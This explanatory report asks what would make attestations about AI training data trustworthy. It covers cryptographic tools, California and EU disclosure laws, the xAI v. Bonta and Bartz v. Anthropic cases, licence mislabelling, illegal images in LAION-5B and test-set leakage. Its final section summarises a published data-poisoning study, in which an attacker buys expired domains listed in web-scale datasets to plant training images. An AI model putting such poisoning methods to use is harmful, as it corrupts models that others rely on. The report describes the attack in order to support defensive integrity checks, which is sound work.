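# What Would Make Training Data Provenance Attestations Trustworthy Enough to Rely On

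## What is a training data provenance attestation, and who relies on it?

A training data provenance attestation is a statement about where an AI model's training data came from, what right the developer had to use it, and what happened to it before and during training. An identified party, usually the developer, makes the statement so that others can act on it without seeing the data themselves.

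Training data is the text, images or records from which a model learns. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. The developer then sells or hosts the weights, which contain no list of sources. A hospital buying the model, a regulator supervising its developer or a court hearing a copyright claim about it therefore starts with what the developer says about the data.

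*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observed that claims about training data rested on trust and reputation, and that a developer who reports its own data to an auditor can falsify the report. Laws that require documentation do not remove this problem because, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out, the documents still depend on the provider's word.

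### Records, descriptions and attestations

Provenance is the record on which an attestation is based. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standards, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which a reader can use to judge the data's quality or trustworthiness. For a training set, that means where the data came from, who held it and what they did to it. A developer can keep such a record without anyone vouching for it.

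Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues give two definitions of "attestation" in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for publishing signed statements about products, and advise writers to make clear which they mean. In product certification, an attestation is a statement, issued after a decision, that a product has been shown to meet specified requirements. In hardware security, it is a process in which a device signs measurements stored in its hardware and whoever asked for them checks the signature. A developer's attestation about training data is closer to the certification sense, but looser, since it need only be a statement of fact by an identified party on which others may rely. Hardware can supply evidence for part of that statement, but it holds no information about, for example, whether a clinic had permission to share its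 patients' notes.

A training data provenance attestation is a claim about the data's origins that a named party makes to someone who will act on it, and that is specific enough to be proven false. Much of what developers publish about their data is too vague to qualify. For example, it is hard to imagine a discovery that would disprove "a diverse mix of public and licensed text". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), words every claim as a property of the model "as attested by identity A", so the reader decides whether to trust A before considering anything else.

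How much assurance an attestation gives depends on its wording. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, advises organisations to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for compromised data can truthfully sign such a certification.

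The relying party is whoever uses the attestation to make a decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for computing devices, puts a verifier between the attester and the relying party, and illustrates two ways to do this with everyday examples. In the first, a traveller shows a birth certificate to the passport agency once, and immigration desks then accept the passport. In the second, a job applicant gives claims about past work to an employer, who contacts the previous employers. Either arrangement would suit training data. An auditor could examine a developer's records and issue a result for many buyers, or a buyer could send the developer's evidence to a specialist it chooses.

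Often nobody can verify a training data provenance attestation. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes the claimant model, a design method that identifies the claim, who makes it, who believes it and acts on it, and who can verify it and catch a false claimant. For website certificates, the owner of a domain can verify the claim, because they can recognise a certificate that nobody should have issued for it. With training data, the people best placed to recognise a false statement, such as an author whose book was included or a patient whose record was, usually cannot see the data.

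### The hospital's model and the five claims

In a hypothetical case, a hospital network wants to buy a language model that drafts triage notes, the short records emergency staff make of a patient's complaint and its urgency. The developer first pretrained the model on corpora (large collections of text) to teach it general language, then fine-tuned it on clinical notes to teach it the task. Before accepting delivery, the hospital will run the model on its own test cases. The developer makes five claims.

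| Claim | What the developer attests | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Pretraining used four named corpora, and fine-tuning used 40,000 notes from three clinics | A fifth corpus, a fourth clinic, or notes that software generated and no clinician wrote |
| Rights | The developer had a licence for all of it | A licence that had lapsed, that did not extend to this use, or that came from someone with no right to grant it |
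| Integrity | The data is unaltered since collection | Any unrecorded change after collection, malicious or accidental |
| Exclusion | The data contained none of the hospital's acceptance-test items | A single test item at any stage of training |
| Binding | The delivered file is the product of that data alone | Training on undeclared data, omission of declared data, or delivery of some other file |

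CoSAI sorts claims into three broader categories: integrity, provenance and general properties. Its integrity claim is about the model file, while the one in the table is about the data. It is useful to separate the table's five claims because each can fail on its own and needs different evidence. The integrity claim can be true of stolen notes, as long as nobody altered them. It can also be true of false notes, if someone planted them in a clinic's system before the developer collected them. The rights claim depends on contracts and permissions outside the data, so reading the notes can't show whether it is true.

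Finding one test item in the training data refutes a claim that the test set was excluded, but confirming the claim requires searching everything the model learned from, including any data the developer has not declared. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) calls it an exclusion attack when a trainer falsely claims to have withheld a sample. For the hospital, such an attack would mean that a good test score might reflect memorized answers.

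The binding claim links the other claims to the model. Choi and colleagues state it formally for a developer who trains on a dataset D\*, obtains weights W\*, and then reports a dataset D. The claim is true only if D is D\*, so that training on the reported data with the reported settings produced W\*. They describe several ways to cheat, including secretly adding data, secretly training on only part of the declared data, and presenting successive snapshots of the weights when no training run led from one to the next. If the binding claim is false, the hospital may have four true statements about a dataset that did not produce its model.

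Taken literally, the claims about origin and binding are false if there is one stray web page among billions. Choi and colleagues accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points, and they aim to catch reports that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. That tolerance seems sensible for general web text, but it is too loose for the exclusion claim if the acceptance test has only a few hundred items.

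### From source to released model

Data passes through six links on its way to the hospital: source, collection, filtering, mixing, training and release.

At the source, a clinician writes a note or somebody publishes a web page. Rights claims often fail at this stage, because the person who later licenses the text may never have held the right to do so. At collection, the name of a corpus may not identify a fixed set of data, because some web corpora are lists of addresses. The NSA and its partners warn that when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the address returns. Two developers who download a corpus of the same name a year apart may therefore hold different text. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, twice a month, so a vandal who edits a page just before one can get the edit into the snapshot before other editors reverse it. Text from a general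 web crawl has no earlier reference copy, so an integrity claim about it can only cover the period after somebody saves a fixed copy.

If the hospital reads "unaltered since collection" literally, the claim is false for any filtered dataset. Developers remove duplicates and spam, and anyone handling clinical notes would want to remove names. A more useful claim is that the developer recorded every change to the data. The NSA guidance describes how to support that claim by signing the original data, storing each lasting revision as a new entry, and having the person who made the revision sign it.

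The exclusion claim also depends on filtering. To remove the hospital's test items, the developer has to match them against the data, and matching can miss near-duplicates that differ in an abbreviation or a line break. A developer who receives the items for filtering could also train on them.

During mixing, the developer decides how much of each corpus to use and how often to repeat it. An extra source can easily enter at this point, such as a folder of machine-written notes that an engineer added to fix a weakness. Proportions matter as well as names, because an accurate list of four corpora is misleading if almost all the data came from one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) accordingly counts sampling policies as part of a dataset's lineage, along with identifiers and versions.

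The binding claim can fail during training. Besides making the substitutions that Choi and colleagues describe, a developer may start from another company's trained weights, in which case the hospital's model also depends on that company's data. The hospital cannot verify the claim by repeating the training run, which would be expensive and, as Aguirre and Millet note, can produce different weights each time even with identical code and data. Technical proofs of training try to get around this.

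CoSAI distinguishes a claim made when training ends from the same claim made at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. An honest developer may also compress the weights to fit the hospital's machines, which produces a new file that needs its own statement. If the developer hosts the model and the hospital only sends it queries, the developer could have one model audited and run another, and according to Aguirre and Millet, users could not tell.

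### Hashes, commitments, signatures and logs

Four tools recur in proposals for making these claims checkable. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

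Suppose one of the three clinics hashes a file of its notes and publishes the hash on 1 March, keeping the notes private. The published hash is a *commitment*. An auditor who receives the file in June can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the clinic had settled on this exact file by 1 March. If the contents were short enough to guess, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched, so the clinic would add a long random string before hashing and reveal it only to the auditor.

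A *digital signature* links the hash to an identity. The clinic publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which it uses to sign a short statement containing the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved that exact statement. The check fails if even one character of the statement has changed, but a thief who copies the secret key can produce signatures that pass.

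The clinic could still sign two conflicting statements and show one to the developer and the other to a regulator. A *transparency log* makes this hard to hide. It is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them unnoticed. The operator keeps publishing a hash of all the entries so far, so if an old entry were changed, the hashes would no longer match those outsiders have saved. The clinic registers its signed statement and gets a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Birkholz and colleagues liken registration to notarisation. If the developer accepts only statements with receipts, the clinic can also discover that its key was stolen by finding a log entry it never made.

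None of these tools tests whether the statement is true. The log service does not need to be able to read it, and Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". If the clinic hashed the wrong file on 1 March, every check in June will still pass. A signed statement about data may also not be linked to any particular model. Tan and colleagues report that developers rarely tie training claims cryptographically to the files they describe. Including the model file's hash in the statement would fix that, but it would not show whether the data produced the weights.

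### How an attestation comes to be false

Suppose 3,000 of the 40,000 notes came from a fourth clinic that never agreed to their use. The hospital faces the same risk however this happened, but the remedy depends on the cause.

A lying developer knows about the fourth clinic and leaves it out. Choi and colleagues assume that such a developer will lie only if it thinks it is very likely to escape detection, so even checking a random sample of the data may deter it. A careless developer signs without opening the delivery, or notices an unfamiliar clinic code and doesn't ask about it. Aguirre and Millet mention competitive pressure and the many unplanned changes that go into getting a product to work, both of which give developers reasons to under-report even when they don't intend to deceive.

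A mistaken developer checked with reasonable care but got it wrong. For example, two clinics might have shared a site code, and the developer's check compared codes. Doing the same kind of check more carefully would not have helped, but comparing the data with the clinics' own counts might have.

One of the three clinics may instead have added the extra notes to its delivery under a forged agreement that the developer believed. The developer's statement would then be sincere and its signature genuine, and the hashes would match from the day the files arrived. Checks on only the developer's handling of the data would all pass. The NSA guidance concludes that certification has to start with the curators who assemble datasets, since the supply chain starts there. A signed statement from the clinic would not have stopped it from lying, but it would have shown that the lie came from the clinic.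 Deception and carelessness can also overlap, as when a developer accepts a forged agreement that one telephone call would have exposed.

Under CoSAI's approach, the consumer responds to a false claim by reducing its trust in whoever made it. This gives a developer with a reputation to protect some reason to be careful, but it takes effect only after the hospital has relied on the model. It also treats a mistaken developer like a dishonest one unless the hospital can find out what the developer knew and checked. The attestation therefore needs to state what it is based on. For the clinical notes, it would record who compared the files with the clinics' agreements, when they did so, and which facts they accepted from the clinics without checking.

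## What must developers disclose about their training data today?

Two laws, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) and the European Union's AI Act, now require AI developers to publish descriptions of their training data. Neither requires developers to say who checked the description or what it was checked against. Japan issued a non-binding transparency code in 2026.

### What the two laws ask for

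California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires any developer that offers a generative AI system to the public in the state to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover twelve topics, which the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists in full. The law covers systems released since January 2022, and fine-tuning an existing model can trigger the requirement again. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or federal defence are exempt. A developer that sold a triage model only to hospitals might also fall outside the law, since Goodwin reads the law as covering systems meant for members of the public.

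Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, meaning those that can serve many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission issued a standard form for the summary in July 2025, that the duty began on 2 August 2025, and that the Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

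Set against the five kinds of claim, the two laws ask for the following.

| Claim | AB 2013 | EU form |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data | Names of large public datasets and crawlers, the most relevant web domains, and the models that generated synthetic data |
| Rights | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the developer has licensing agreements, and how it respects opt-outs |
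| Integrity | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Nothing on tampering |
| Exclusion | Nothing | How the developer keeps out illegal content |
| Binding | Nothing that identifies a model file | The model's name, and any earlier model it modifies |

AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose the data's purpose, quantity and type, the date it was first used, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information.

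California's bill originally required more detail. Shen and colleagues report that after opponents objected that the bill was vague, hard to comply with and a threat to trade secrets, legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary", and the Senate version allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in under 300 words. It lists their sources as publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Almost any text would fit that list. If the hospital's developer described its data this broadly, the description would still be true despite the undeclared fourth clinic.

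Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a longer summary that mentions a general-purpose web crawler, but Goodwin found that neither company identifies a specific dataset. The summary from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

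The EU form gets developers to disclose more about where their data came from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. But OpenAI lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources", where the form calls for the most relevant domain names crawled.

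Outsiders can check a few of these statements. OpenAI writes that GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages not to visit. A site owner who has barred GPTBot can check the server's logs for later visits, although an occasional visit would not disprove a statement about how the crawler is designed. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records a similar statement from Anthropic about its own crawler, along with the claim that site operators can easily identify its visits. Checking logs for either crawler would not reveal pages that the developer obtained through a dataset someone else had collected.

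A reader can also compare a developer's summaries with each other. OpenAI's California summary dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but its EU summary gives the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Both start dates could be right if OpenAI later acquired older crawls made by someone else, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

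Anthropic's statement about quantity looks doubtful for a different reason. It describes datasets of "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers this far too low, since Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The EU form doesn't help much with such comparisons because its highest band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 and GPT-6 Astra would both fall in it.

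OpenAI tells Californians that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright", and Anthropic uses similar words. Neither company claims there that it had permission, so a developer with no licences could truthfully publish the same statement. Google comes closer to claiming permission. Shen and colleagues quote its statement that it uses protected datasets "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". But the second half covers any use that Google believes to be lawful without a licence, so finding an unlicensed book in the data would not refute the statement. The EU form includes a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI ticked "Other", which is not an option for any other yes-or-no question in its summary, and described broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content.

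OpenAI makes no integrity claim in either document. It mentions removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety, but provides no record of the changes or hash of the result. Goodwin reports that Anthropic describes tools for obscuring sensitive data. This shows that Anthropic changes some data deliberately, but it would not help anyone detect a change Anthropic did not intend.

OpenAI comes closest to an exclusion claim when it writes that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's data using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal". This describes a procedure but does not guarantee that nothing from a listed site got through. Neither law requires developers to disclose whether test questions were in the training data, and OpenAI does not say in either summary, so the hospital could not learn from them whether the data included its acceptance test.

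The binding claim is almost absent. In its EU summary, OpenAI names a model and says it is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. But OpenAI gives no hash of the model file, and it applies its statements about data types and quantities to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which may include versions it had not yet trained when it published the summary.

Johnston also doubts that Anthropic examined its data before writing its California summary. He ran the text through Pangram, a detector of machine-written prose, which classified all of it as AI-generated. That result alone is weak evidence of inaccuracy, since a careful person can use a model to write up facts they have checked. His stronger evidence is that when he gave Claude the statute and asked for a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary company, some of the phrases it produced were nearly identical to Anthropic's.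 If Claude can write such phrases without any facts about the data, their presence in a disclosure is no evidence that anyone examined the data. Anthropic also refers readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston could not find them in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. He still thinks Anthropic's summary may be better than those of its peers.

### xAI v. Bonta

A federal appeals court is now considering how much detail California may demand. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its limited summary the next day. xAI complained, among other things, that the law is too vague to follow. According to PPC Land, the company asked in its filing whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or would have to list particular collections, such as the Library of Congress.

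xAI's trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The company regards its choice of datasets, and how it uses them, as valuable because rivals do not know them. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes its precautions, which include confidentiality agreements and restricted access to the places where it stores data. xAI argues that forced publication would either take the secrets outright or reduce their value so much that it amounts to a taking.

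Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. On the claim about lost value, a court would also weigh the law's public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh doubts that it could, since AI regulation was only beginning when xAI made its investments. But the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that a company has a stronger case if it developed the information before the duty to disclose it existed.

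On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This argument is more persuasive for the name of an unusual archive, which might well help a competitor, than for a phrase like "public internet data", which would not. But naming an archive also helps make a claim about the data's origin specific enough for relying parties to check.

xAI's other main argument is that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which consumers can use to compare systems. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta calls this "classic commercial speech", a category in which governments have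 more freedom to require disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records that the institute, which campaigns on free speech, filed a brief supporting the law.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. PPC Land reports his reasons. xAI had written in generalities about the industry and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. In response to xAI's argument that the law was vague, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

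The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only the injunction, and the law remains in force.

California has defended AB 2013 partly by arguing that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj pointed out in January that xAI's case would weaken if the attorney general treated summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's as sufficient. But after winning on the argument that high-level descriptions are enough, the state would find it awkward to insist on named datasets.

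### Three gaps, and the example of food labels

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws like these would fall short even if every developer published something. They identify gaps in what the laws specify, how authorities enforce them, and what effect the published information has.

The specification gap is the difference between the information a law requires developers to disclose and the information needed to serve the law's purpose. To find out whether a model was trained on her records, a patient must be able to ask about those records and get a yes or no answer. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and find that no current policy requires it. The hospital would need the same access to check whether the training data included its test items. To judge whether the clinical notes were representative of its patients, it would need a large random sample or the whole dataset,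 and a high-level summary provides neither that data nor membership access.

US nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often take as their model, illustrate the enforcement gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, nevertheless stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue, although competitors can, as when the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate.

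Defenders of AB 2013 view food labels more positively. An article in Tech Policy Press lists them among the disclosure rules that industry resisted but that ultimately made products safer. Both accounts could be correct, since having to label a product can lead a manufacturer to improve the recipe even if the label gives the wrong figure for vitamin C. But a buyer relying on a particular statement needs that statement to be true. Training data is also harder to inspect than food. A laboratory can buy a tin and measure its contents, whereas Shen and colleagues consider AB 2013's general statistics impossible to verify from the model alone.

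AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they could not collect civil penalties. The maximum EU fine is much larger. Shen and colleagues put it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the AI Act's transparency provisions.

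There is little sign of enforcement so far. Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026 that California's attorney general had not issued guidance or begun any action. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, but at the end of November Popular AI still described enforcement action only as a possibility. Orr (2026) noted in October, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that Europe's disclosure duty had recently come into effect, and mentioned no fines.

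The prospect of fines may already have had some effect. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The duty to publish had by then been in force for almost a year, but the Commission's power to fine was due to begin within days. It is easy to check that a document exists, but Shen and colleagues doubt that existing agencies have the expertise to check whether it is accurate.

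The impact gap concerns what readers can do with a disclosure. Most consumers would struggle to interpret a full account of a training set, so Shen and colleagues want laws to serve intermediaries who can interpret it, such as journalists and researchers. A hospital network could hire someone to interpret it, but might still have no alternative to a model whose data it dislikes. If every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get, the other models will have been trained on much the same data.

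Developers can also respond to a disclosure law by declaring more than they know. After the US began requiring sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it as an ingredient because manufacturers risked less by over-reporting it than by omitting it. Similarly, a developer can state that its data "may include personal information" without checking whether it does, and nobody can show that the statement is false.

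### The cost of candour, and Bartz v. Anthropic

A developer that knows exactly what is in its data may still have good reason not to disclose it. Shen and colleagues point out that full disclosure under AB 2013 can invite copyright or privacy suits, so a developer may rationally prefer to risk the smaller penalty for disclosing too little. Orr likewise finds that copyright litigation has encouraged opacity. Some companies have also opposed stronger duties, including a form of membership access. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI lawyer asked legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

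In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate collections, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would reach that sum after 600,000 violations. In June 2025, before the settlement, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on how it had obtained the books, which a careful origin claim would record.

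The case also produced detail missing from the public summaries. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, a company cannot provide only a high-level summary. The litigation identified the collections Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Johnston notes that Anthropic mentions none of them in its California summary, writing only that its data "may include" material covered by others' rights.

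The summary could still be accurate despite this contrast, because AB 2013 covers data used to develop systems released since 2022, and a company can download a book without training a released model on it. Johnston treats the collections as training data that Anthropic should have disclosed, but a reader of the summary cannot tell whether they were used for training. He raises a similar doubt about printed books. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, yet the sources it lists are essentially web crawling and commercial arrangements with third parties. Scanned books would fit these categories only if an outside company had supplied them.

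Discovery is available only to people with grounds to sue, usually long after the developer has trained the model. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, another copyright case, the court allowed data owners to inspect training data, but Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact strings of text will overlook paraphrases and translations.

A company's answers may also be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in September 2026 at which copyright plaintiffs objected that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The plaintiffs could take their objection to a judge who could order a fuller answer, but AB 2013 gives no such opportunity to a hospital that doubts what a developer has posted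 on its website.

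## What do careless and forged attestations let through?

A false statement about training data can hide unlicensed text, illegal images, inflated test scores or behaviour deliberately planted in the model. Most documented cases involve carelessness. Researchers know about deliberate tampering mainly from experiments in which they altered training data themselves and measured how the resulting models behaved.

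### Licence labels copied without checking

A developer who downloads a dataset often learns its licence from a label on the hosting site. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared such labels with the licences the datasets' creators had chosen. The team, which included legal experts, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections, looking for a licence the creators had given to the data itself.

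On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, 69% of the datasets had no licence label. The share was 72% on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 70% on Papers with Code, an index of research. A search for the missing licences cut the share with no known licence to 30%, so many of the datasets had a licence that nobody had copied to the site.

The team also reports that the three sites labelled between 16% and 29% of the datasets too permissively. Those rates include blank labels on datasets whose authors had restricted their use. Of the 432 datasets the team found to be limited to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. According to the team, contributors often assumed that the licence on a repository's code also covered its data.

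Some of these restrictions are open to dispute. The team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its output, as a non-commercial licence, although the terms may not bind someone who never agreed to them. On the other hand, it assumed that dataset creators had rights to license, when many had only compiled other people's text. A developer could therefore copy a label correctly and still make a false rights claim.

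Other developers build on mislabelled datasets and models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled Apache-2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. Of the 21 datasets that its developers say they trained it on, nine have no declared licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. Developers have used the model in 1,656 applications, and they can't tell from its label that either problem exists.

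When a chain began with a dataset that had no declared licence, the model had a definite one 88.8% of the time. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but each category of restrictive licence survived in less than 7%. The most influential tenth of the unlicensed datasets, which were at the start of many chains, accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. One unlicensed dataset, a large text collection called The Pile, reached 2,139 applications.

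A changed label does not prove that anyone broke the law. Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels, not the legal texts behind them. Whether a model has to inherit its data's terms depends partly on whether training is fair use, and US courts have reached different results on that question. The study's sample also leaves out most models, since only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

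Even a correct permissive label may not be enough, because permissive licences have conditions too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets it examined lacked the licence text that users must pass on. Of the models trained on datasets that included both the text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice.

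The hospital's developer could therefore check the labels on its four corpora, find that they all permit commercial use, and sincerely attest that it had a licence for everything. If the attestation recorded that the developer had checked only the labels, the hospital would at least know to ask who had assigned them.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of the web addresses and captions of about five billion images. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that published it, had said it applied "rigorous filters to detect and remove illegal content", according to Fortune (2023).

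In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) puts the count at 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties had validated 1,008.

David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune that he started work in September after a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) describes how the group then used hashing to identify known images. This method can find only images that someone has already catalogued, and the group checked only part of the dataset, so the true number is probably higher.

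LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, while it checked them. It later rereleased LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The removal could not affect copies that other people had already made, or models that developers had already trained.

Thiel had the impression that the dataset was built by AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures, which suggests carelessness rather than deceit. A developer who repeated LAION's statement about filters would have passed on a false claim in good faith. Outsiders could discover the mistake because LAION had published its list. If a company had kept the same list private, no outsider would have seen the keywords.

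### Test items in the training data

Careless records also make test scores less reliable. Mahari and colleagues list leakage between training and test data as one consequence of not knowing what a dataset contains. Leakage can be accidental, because people copy questions from public tests into web pages and forum posts, and dataset builders repackage old collections under new names. A developer who knows only a collection's name may not realise that it contains test questions.

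*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested for the effect with more than a thousand newly commissioned problems in the style of GSM8k, a widely used public test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the public test. The strongest models of the time showed little difference.

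The distortion is easy to estimate. Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of unfamiliar questions correctly, a fraction *c* of the test has leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its expected score is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*). If the hospital's acceptance test has 300 items and a pass mark of 80%, a model that answers 78% of unfamiliar questions correctly should fail. But if 60 of the items were in its training data, its expected score rises to 82.4%, and it will probably pass.

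A leak also raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. By the formula, if the same 60 items leak, a model that can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions gains eight points, and one that can answer 95% gains one. If the hospital is comparing several models, leaked items will make the weaker ones look closer to the best than they are.

### Altering a dataset after publication

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) whether an outsider could get such material into a large dataset. They studied ten datasets that, like LAION-5B, are lists of web addresses, and considered an attacker who buys expired domains on those lists.

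Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, another image dataset, would have cost $60. To test whether that much would matter, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. People were still downloading these datasets years after publication, and the researchers counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have affected.

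The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack, but by August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals. They looked at a few thousand of the sites responsible, and none seemed malicious. An integrity claim about such a dataset would therefore be false even if nobody had tampered with the images, and a developer who insisted on exact matches would have to discard nearly half of the dataset.

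Since then, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets have adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, in which the maintainer publishes a hash of each item and the downloader checks the downloaded item against it. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the available download tools did not check them.

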